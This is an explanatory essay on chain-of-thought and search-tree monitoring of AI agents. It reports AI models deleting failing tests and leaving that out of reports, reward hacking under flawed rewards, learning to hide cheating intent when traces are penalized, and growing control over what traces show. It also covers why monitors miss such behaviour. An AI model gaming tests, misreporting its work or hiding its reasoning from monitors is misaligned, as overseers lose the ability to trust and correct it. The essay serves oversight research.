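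A monitor that reads the whole search tree is more likely to raise a false alarm than one that reads a single path. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless nodes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4% for a path of four nodes and 70% for a tree of 120. A monitor for complete trees would need a much lower error rate, or a second stage of review to sort its alarms.

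Developers may also lack examples of harmless exploration. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted the actions in human expert demonstrations for an online-shopping test and found that about 0.1% were moves such as "next page" and "back". They argue that expert demonstrations leave out the exploratory steps. A monitor trained on such records might treat ordinary backtracking as suspicious.

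### Paths, cards and complete logs

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Meta in which one language model takes two roles, each with a very different record of the same search. In the Execution role, the model does the work, such as reading documents or editing code, and sees only the path that led to its current state. At the end of each segment, it either proposes a final solution or saves a new node with a short summary, called a card. In the Reflection role, the model sees a card for every node on every branch. It picks a node to resume, writes an instruction for the next segment, and approves or rejects proposed solutions. The harness, the software around the model, restores the chosen state.

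These trees have few nodes because each node covers many steps. They averaged 5.8 nodes on easy research questions and 9.1 on hard ones. Late in training, 59% of the research searches that the team inspected had branched. On software tasks, the trained agent returned to an earlier node in 12% of runs, down from 43% before training. So how much an overseer misses by reading only the path depends on the task and the training.

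The trained agent answered 48.8% of the research questions correctly, compared with 41.5% for an agent that kept its whole history in one context, but it generated about seven times as many tokens. It also solved 54.9% of the software tasks, compared with 43.3% for a rival design trained from the same model. The models had 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the team trained each version only once.

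Now suppose that an agent of this kind deletes the failing test on one branch, goes back, and repairs the bug on another.

| What a monitor reads | What it learns about the deleted test |
|---|---|
| Final path | Nothing, because the restored code still contains the test |
| Cards | Whatever the model wrote, perhaps "this approach did not fix the bug" |
| Cards and a list of changed files | That the branch changed the test file, but not why |
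| Complete log | The command, the tool's response and any written reasoning |

On software tasks, TreeFlex provides the third kind of record. The harness attaches a "trusted receipt" to each card. The receipt lists the changed files and the tests that ran. The model doesn't write it, so it is better evidence than the card.

A card is weak evidence partly because the model can leave things out. To penalize research that strayed from the instruction, TreeFlex used a second model to judge each action instead of the final report, because a report can omit work or credit it to the wrong step.

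Training doesn't directly reward complete cards either. Every output in a search shares the same reward for a correct final result, and the few penalties are for things like failed tool calls. Because the model uses its cards to decide where to search next, training should discourage cards that misdirect the search. But once the harness has restored a deleted test, the deletion doesn't affect the next decision, so omitting it from the card doesn't reduce the model's reward. In the case described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview left a deleted test file out of its final report.

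Cards can also contain unintentional mistakes. In one TreeFlex search, the model had to name a song whose video appeared in a December between 2013 and 2016. It found press releases from December 2015, which fit, but wrongly concluded that they conflicted with the date requirement. In the Reflection role, it then started again from the root. It later returned to the node, reread the sources and realized that the date was in range. An overseer who had only the first card could not have caught the error.

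Even the program's own tree may be incomplete. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a tree-search agent that tunes the training of language models. When the agent repairs a failed training run, the program moves the successful version higher in the tree and prunes the chain of failed repairs. To see those failed repairs, an overseer would need a separate log that the program only adds to.

Even with a complete log, an overseer still has to understand it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three language models grade models' security reviews, given the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. On reviews by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the panel's grades matched the human ones 42% of the time. Giving every review the most common grade would have matched 53% of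 the time. Across three reviewed models, the panel marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

Two human experts given the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was not impossible. In one case, the reviewed model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would cause a memory overflow. The panel unanimously accepted this claim, but both experts rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

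No published study appears to have tested how well monitors perform when they can read a complete search tree. The TreeFlex experiments measured task success and cost. A complete log would probably reveal more than cards do, but nobody seems to have measured how much more a monitor would catch or how many more false alarms it would raise.

### Going back may not undo the action

A dropped branch can be an option that the program scored but never tried, or a series of actions that it carried out. Returning to an earlier state may not undo those actions, so the chosen path can leave out actions whose effects remain. The program can restore code from a saved copy, but it can't recall an email, and it can bring back a deleted customer record only if a copy exists.

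*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree-search agent for websites that is designed to account for this. The agent treats an action as destructive if the action changes something lasting, such as data on the website's server, and as safe if it changes only the current page, as scrolling does.

The agent checks for destructive actions twice. Before acting, it flags most button clicks and any press of the Enter key, but not buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". Afterwards, it checks the network traffic for POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests, which usually change data, whereas GET requests normally just fetch it. If the second check confirms a change, the agent marks all earlier states as invalid and makes the current state the new root of its search tree. It also prefers safe actions to destructive ones early in the search.

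The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. False alarms make the agent more cautious than it needs to be, which is tolerable. Missed actions are more serious, and the 37% figure doesn't measure them. For example, the first check treats links as safe and the second treats GET requests as safe, so a link that deleted something through a GET request would pass both. The second check also can detect a change only after it has happened.

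WebOperator also tests its route back to an earlier page before using it. Earlier agents usually reset the website and replayed every action from the start. WebOperator opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page it can reach by URL, and replays the few remaining steps there. Before each step, it compares the page with a copy saved on the first visit. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged. But both tabs use the same website, so replaying an action that the agent had wrongly classed as safe could repeat its effect.

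The agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 54.6% of 812 tasks on simulated websites, compared with 37.2% for the best earlier tree-search agent. About 40% of its successes involved at least one backtrack. On a subset of 155 tasks, adding plain tree search to a simpler agent lowered its success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%. Handling destructive actions and saving return points made no overall difference to that rate. Better rules for choosing actions raised it to 58.7%, and testing return paths raised it to 60.0%, a gain of two tasks. These figures count only completed tasks, so they don't show how much damage the checks prevented.

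Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, try to make more of an agent's actions reversible. Their software saves "statepoints", each covering the files and running programs in the agent's sandbox and the state of any outside service the agent has changed. (TreeFlex restores files but not running programs.) The agent, its harness or a user can then return to a statepoint or start a separate branch from it.

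Outside services rarely let an agent save and restore their data, so Planarian prepares an undo action for each change. For a database, it copies the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows it changed. It performs these steps as a single transaction, so they all succeed or all fail. To go back, it applies the undo actions in reverse order. It refuses to carry out any request it can't find a way to reverse.

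That rule would forbid sending an email, and an agent that can't do anything irreversible is of limited use in an office. The prototype can undo changes only in SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. Restoring a record also doesn't erase what someone learned by reading it in the meantime.

Saving and restoring with Planarian added only 1% to 3% to completion time on system and database administration tasks. In a Mario game, an agent that could go back to statepoints scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't, and in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft it scored 1.4 times as high. The ability to go back doesn't account for the whole improvement, because saving statepoints without ever going back also raised scores, perhaps by affecting the timing of the games. The tests didn't examine whether an overseer could use the system to prevent harm.

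Planarian keeps a description of each statepoint and the outcomes of earlier attempts from it, and it doesn't erase the agent's memory of those attempts. This is meant to stop the agent from repeating a failure, but it would also help an overseer. The more fully a system restores the environment, the less evidence of a dropped branch remains in it, so an overseer has to rely more on records like these.

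### Attempts that run in parallel

Best-of-n sampling and majority voting leave unused attempts rather than dropped branches. When the TreeFlex team ran its agent eight times on each research question and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 53.9%. The eight runs together made an average of 153 different search queries per question. A single run made about 21, so an overseer who read only one run would have missed most of the queries.

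Unused attempts can contain behavior that the chosen one doesn't. If a model tries something harmful in 2% of its attempts and the system runs 50 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will include the harmful behavior. The chosen attempt will include it only 2% of the time if the choice has nothing to do with that behavior, though a flawed scorer could make this much more likely, as with the exploits described earlier. A developer who throws away the other 49 attempts loses a good sample of how the model behaves on that task.

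The attempts also need to be isolated from one another. If all 50 can use the same email account, 50 people may get a message even though the system keeps only one attempt. Planarian blocks a separate branch from using an outside service unless that service supports branches of its own.

### What providers keep and what users see

The summaries that most users receive in place of raw traces can also hide the search inside a single model call. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that a provider's summary may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, and may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction. Those parts would reveal a dropped idea. The researchers didn't test these claims, and a good summary could in principle report that the model considered and rejected a harmful plan.

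Providers may keep more than they show. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to govern AI systems after training, compares providers' documentation as of May 2026. OpenAI kept logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default. Customers could apply to have their content left out of these logs, or to have OpenAI retain no data at all. Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, had a standard monitoring period of 90 days, or 60 days for certain models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Customers using other companies' models could also have Google log requests and responses to a database the customers owned.

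The providers also report how many reasoning tokens a model used. A customer may therefore know that a model wrote 20,000 tokens before answering but be unable to read any of them.

These arrangements can leave the provider and the customer each with only part of the record of a search. If the customer's own program runs the tree, the provider receives a series of separate requests. It may store the text of each one, but it doesn't necessarily know how the requests fit together, which branches the program kept, or what happened when the customer's software carried out an action. The customer knows all of that but may have only summaries of the reasoning at each node. If the provider retains no data, there may be no readable copy of the full reasoning. An accident investigation would need records from both, and the provider's might be gone after a month.

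### A model that writes several thoughts at once

Another approach is to give a model more places to write what it is considering. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write several streams of text at once. On each pass, the model adds up to one token to every stream, and each stream can draw on the earlier text of all the others. The largest version, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, has one stream for input, one for the visible answer and eight for internal thoughts. The researchers hoped the extra streams would give the model room to express concerns that don't help it solve the task and so might not appear in an ordinary trace.

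They compared the 27-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter version with the ordinary models they started from. Another language model read the outputs and reasoning and judged them:

| Share of cases | 8B ordinary | 8B streams | 27B ordinary | 27B streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discusses being monitored | 37% | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| Reasoning discusses it, but the answer doesn't | 37% | 58% | 78% | 74% |
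| Monitor identifies the type of covert behavior | 30% | 43% | 26% | 44% |
| Reasoning raises a relevant concern that the answer omits | 7% | 42% | 6% | 44% |

The last row shows the clearest change. It covers cases where, for example, a medical risk appears in a model's internal streams but not in its answer to the user. Su and colleagues count a higher figure as better because a monitor could see the concern. But the figure would also rise if the model disclosed less in its answers, which would be worse for the user.

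The monitor's results are less certain. The tests had six types of covert behavior, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The monitor's 44% accuracy is well above that but far from reliable. The 95% confidence intervals for the ordinary and stream models also overlap at both sizes. At the larger size, the interval is 14% to 38% for the ordinary model and 30% to 58% for the stream model.

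The format may not have caused the improvement either. The researchers trained the stream models on 3,864 synthetic conversations in which stronger models had filled in the internal streams, then compared them with models that had no such training. The stream models may have learned to voice concerns from these examples, and an ordinary model trained on similar text might do the same. The researchers also didn't test whether the thoughts in the streams affected the answers.

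The design has an advantage over other kinds of parallel reasoning, in which branches can't read one another and merge only at the end. A stream that audits the work can respond while another stream is still solving the problem. But the researchers gave the eight internal streams different roles, rather than assigning them to different branches of a search. If a stream drops one approach and starts another, both appear in the same column of text. A search program that calls the model many times would still have to save the streams from every branch.

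## Will models keep their search in readable text?

This oversight depends on models continuing to write their search in words. They could stop because training teaches them to leave parts of it out, because long traces are expensive, or because new designs let them do more computation between words.

### Penalizing bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized models for writing plans to cheat. According to the summary in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the models learned to hide their intent and kept cheating.

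Suppose, for example, that a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. Cheating always passes, honest work passes 30% of the time, and the model loses half a point for any mention of cheating in its trace.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 |
| Works honestly and never mentions cheating | 0.3 |
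| Considers cheating in writing, rejects it and works honestly | −0.2 |

Training pushes the model toward the second row. The last row gets the least reward, so the penalty also discourages the written rejections an overseer would want to see.

OpenAI tries not to grade traces for this reason, but in May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded them while training several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, outside reviewers mostly agreed but described a case that the measurements would miss. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewers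 estimated about a 3% chance of something like this. Written rejections of bad plans may be just as rare, so they could disappear in the same way.

Grading only the final output can still train a model to make its trace look safe. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking traces as well. Second, because a model's output depends on its trace, a safe-looking trace may make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both.

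### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

A trace can also become misleading when nobody is trying to make the model look safe. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (October 2026) trained three open models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks. For each task, one copy of a model got a reward that matched the instructions, and another got a flawed reward that favored something else. Both rewards depended only on the output.

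The table gives averages over the three models. The hack rate is the share of outputs that did what the flawed reward favored. Monitorability is the combined score described earlier, adjusted for hacks that would have happened anyway. A monitor that guessed at random would score at least 0.25.

| Task | What the flawed reward favored | Hack rate, correct reward | Hack rate, flawed reward | Monitorability |
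|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Going over the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |
| All tasks | | 5% | 87% | 0.13 |

The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the first task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that amount. On the programming task, some traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing a weaker monitor with Luna had raised the average score by only 0.09, because a stronger monitor can't detect information that isn't in the trace.

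These hacks are easy, so the models didn't need to reason about them in writing, which fits the limits of the necessity argument described earlier. A plan in the trace to follow the rules is therefore weak evidence that the model followed them. The experiment was extreme in that the flawed rewards contradicted the task on every example, whereas a real flaw might affect only a few. But monitorability was low even without an open contradiction, averaging only 0.19 on that task when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompts.

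Their remedy is to make the reward part of what the model writes about:

1. After a first training run, another language model compares outputs that earned high and low rewards and describes what the reward seems to favor.
2. A fresh copy of the original model starts training, with this description added to half of its prompts.
3. The update leaves the description out of the prompt, so the model learns to write about the reward without being told about it.

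Average monitorability rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and traces now included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still hacked 79% of the time. On the scoring task, the monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. A developer with a good description of the flaw might do better to fix the reward.

### Can models control what they write?

So far, the omissions have been side effects of training. A model that could deliberately shape its trace would be a more serious problem for overseers, but in March 2026 OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that models were bad at this.

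The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing benchmarks and adding one instruction about the trace to each, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The 13 models they tested followed the instruction while reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it.

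Larger models had somewhat more control, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Control fell more than tenfold in one small open model during reinforcement learning. It also fell as models reasoned for longer, which suggests that models would be least able to disguise their reasoning on hard problems, since these call for long traces and a lot of search.

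Six months later, a new model did not fit this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares traces of similar length, from 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of its traces, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's control also rose during reinforcement learning instead of falling. OpenAI doesn't know why, but it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces. It also found that control rose together with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

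Other developers have reported smaller changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind found no more control in Gemini 4 Argon than in an earlier Gemini model after adjusting for trace length.

A high score doesn't mean that a model hides anything, because following a harmless instruction is probably an imperfect stand-in for concealment. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared twelve models and found that those better at adding to a trace or changing its style tended to be easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out were sometimes harder to monitor. A single average doesn't show this difference, and the ability to leave things out matters most for dropped branches. Astra improved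 on all eight types of instruction in OpenAI's tests.

The necessity argument still has some support. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires in text about something else. Astra's control over what it writes therefore matters most on tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning, and there are now many more of these tasks.

### What shorter traces leave out

Long traces cost time and money, so developers train models to write less. In one method, from the team behind the Kimi models, the model solves the same problem several times, and each correct solution gets a bonus or penalty in proportion to

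0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

A model could solve the 24 puzzle correctly in three ways. The first solution goes straight to the fraction and takes 100 tokens. The second tries 8 × 3 first and takes 200. The third also considers and rejects the factorial and checks its answer, and takes 300. Their rewards are +0.5, 0 and −0.5 because the tokens spent on rejected ideas and checking count against a solution, so training favors the one with no backtracking.

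Other methods probably remove different text. Stopping a model once its answer has settled, as Boppana and colleagues did with a probe, cuts late checks but leaves early failed attempts. Training on traces without their decorative steps could remove text from anywhere. A length penalty probably removes reversals and failed attempts early in training, because the model can give a correct answer without them, but published studies don't seem to have measured this.

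Much of the lost text would be clutter, such as a fourth check of the same sum, which gives an overseer almost no new information. But a step counts as decorative whenever it doesn't affect the answer. If a coding model considers deleting a test, rejects the idea and fixes the bug, cutting the rejected idea wouldn't change the fix, so a method that protects accuracy could still cut it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, before and after training them to give shorter responses. They trained the models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. Besides the Kimi method, they tried cutting off any response that passed a fixed limit and giving the model a target length in the prompt. They tested three target lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and setting.

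They measured faithfulness by how well a trace helps other models predict the answer to a similar question. If a is the predictors' accuracy, the score is

(a with the trace − a without it) ÷ (1 − a without it)

If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. This score fell in 11 of the 15 combinations. In Olmo3-7B, traces with a target length became about 70% shorter, and the score fell from 38.4% to about 21%.

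The main reason was that the trained models more often gave different answers to the same question, not that text was missing from their traces. No trace can make an inconsistent model predictable. Changes in the score correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and more weakly with changes in trace length (0.46). In one case, the score rose even though traces became 65% shorter.

Monitorability held up better. In one test, the prompt revealed the user's opinions, and the monitor had to tell whether they had influenced the answer. No model's score fell by more than 0.08, even with traces up to 70% shorter. In another test, medical questions included a misleading sentence, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2 with the shortest target, 512 tokens. The smallest model's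 score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The heavily shortened traces failed in two ways. In one model, the monitor judged that 40% of traces ignored the misleading sentence, up from 6%. In another, the traces still mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds. The amount of shortening mattered more than the final length. Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 with the shortest target, while another model with shorter traces but milder training scored 0.83.

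Moderate shortening therefore seems to keep the evidence a monitor needs to detect an outside influence. The tests didn't cover agents or measure whether the shortened text still included ideas that the model had considered and rejected.

Results for Astra suggest that short traces make leading models harder to monitor too. Astra's scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests fell mostly because its traces were shorter, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap with GPT-5.6 Sol mostly closed when Astra wrote longer traces. It remained on two tests because Astra gave reasons that seemed unrelated to what had influenced its answer.

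On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra scored slightly higher than Sol when both wrote long traces. OpenAI found that the monitor had raised false alarms about Sol, partly because Sol's traces included hacks that it had tried and then reversed. A model could therefore score higher on such a test by leaving abandoned hacks out of its trace, even though an overseer would then learn less.

### Reasoning between the words

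Changing a model's architecture could reduce its need for written search. As noted in the necessity argument, an ordinary language model can send a result back to its first layer only by writing a token and reading it. Picking that token discards most of the vector, or list of numbers, that the last layer produced. Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so one token can carry at most log₂(151,936), or about 17 bits, while a vector holds thousands of numbers. Latent reasoning postpones picking a token. In 2024, Hao and colleagues trained a model to use the vector itself as its next input, which they called continuous thought. More recent "looped" models send the vector through the same layers many times before they write each token.

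Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that can repeat, and two closing layers. If the block runs once, a vector passes through eight layers before the model writes a token. If it runs 30 times, the vector passes through 2 + (30 × 4) + 2 = 124 layers. In the earlier simplified calculation, each layer performs one step of a 600-step task. The model would then have to write at least 74 tokens to carry results forward with eight layers per token, but only four with 124.

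Huginn's developers varied the number of repeats during training, so its closing layers learned to work with the vector from any repeat. Cui and Ye could therefore read the model's answer at every step:

hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁)

pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the vector after i repeats, R is the repeating block and C is the closing layers. The softmax function turns C's output into probabilities, so pᵢ gives the exact probabilities the model would output if it stopped after i repeats. The logit lens described earlier gives only an estimate, because ordinary models aren't trained to stop partway.

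The test had 260 four-option questions, and the researchers ran each one with the options in 25 different orders. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model first spread its probability over the options, then favored "fish", and finally moved to the right answer, "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three steps in a row, and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which they compare with a chance rate of 25%. But the three wrong options account for all the backtracks counted, so a third is a fairer baseline. Either the model never abandoned a right answer, or the count leaves those cases out.

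Accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked. The model reached the right answer in 52% of backtracks, so if the 34% is a relative difference, accuracy in the other cases would be about 39%. This doesn't show that backtracking improved accuracy, because the model may have backtracked on different questions from the ones it answered without backtracking. Preventing the model from changing its answer would be a better test.

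In a more controlled comparison, Cui and Ye kept the questions the same but replaced the plausible wrong options with unrelated ones. The model's probabilities took 54% more steps to settle with the plausible options than with the unrelated ones. When no option was right, they never settled. The model's internal search therefore responds to how difficult the choice is, at least in this small model.

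### How much a readout could replace

For a multiple-choice question, this kind of readout is in some ways better than a written trace. It shows every change in the leading answer, including changes the model might never write down, and it doesn't depend on the model describing itself honestly.

The readout shows much less about the model's reasons. An overseer can see that the model moved from "fish" to "echinoderm" but not which fact changed the answer. If a looped coding model were choosing between deleting a test and repairing the bug, a readout might show the probability of a delete command rising and then falling. It wouldn't show whether the model rejected the deletion because it was wrong or because a reviewer would notice.

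The overseer would also have to know what to look for. Cui and Ye tracked four listed answers, but a plan can span hundreds of tokens and take a form nobody listed. With 30 repeats per token, a 1,000-token response would produce 30,000 sets of probabilities. Each set shows only what the model would write if it stopped at that point, so an idea could affect later steps without becoming a likely output. Cui and Ye note that nobody has tested the method on larger looped models or open-ended tasks.

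No company has confirmed that a leading model uses latent reasoning. In September 2026, journalists reported that Astra has a looped design, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't account for Astra's greater control over its trace. Outsiders who don't know a model's design can't tell how much of its search could happen without appearing in its text.

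### What developers could disclose

In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed that developers regularly publish evidence on five conditions that trace monitoring depends on.

| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model writes a trace and needs it for complex reasoning | Raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read the trace | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
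| The trace reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behavior | The share of harmful behavior that escapes it |
| Reading the trace adds something to watching actions | How much detection improves with the trace |

The conditions must all hold. A looped model could write clear, honest text and still fail the first condition if it did its important reasoning outside that text. Davies and Bearman therefore added architecture to their proposal, alongside access to the traces.

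They also examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish. All three fully reported the last item and partly reported the other four. But the companies use different tests and definitions, so their results are hard to compare, and outsiders usually can't reproduce them without the raw traces. Developers have reasons to withhold the traces, since competitors could train models on them and a trace may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

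Greenblatt and colleagues propose a more direct measure of architecture, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as written text. In the simplified count above, looping raises Huginn's opaque serial depth from eight layers to 124. Shah and Dragan would go further and require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor.

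Davies and Bearman argue that publishing the figures would give each company some assurance that its competitors are also making the sacrifices needed to keep traces readable. They accept that disclosure alone may not be enough, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline and released the model anyway. Their five measures also don't track whether rejected ideas remain in the trace. Outsiders with access to raw traces could measure that by comparing how often successive models write down a harmful option and then reject it.
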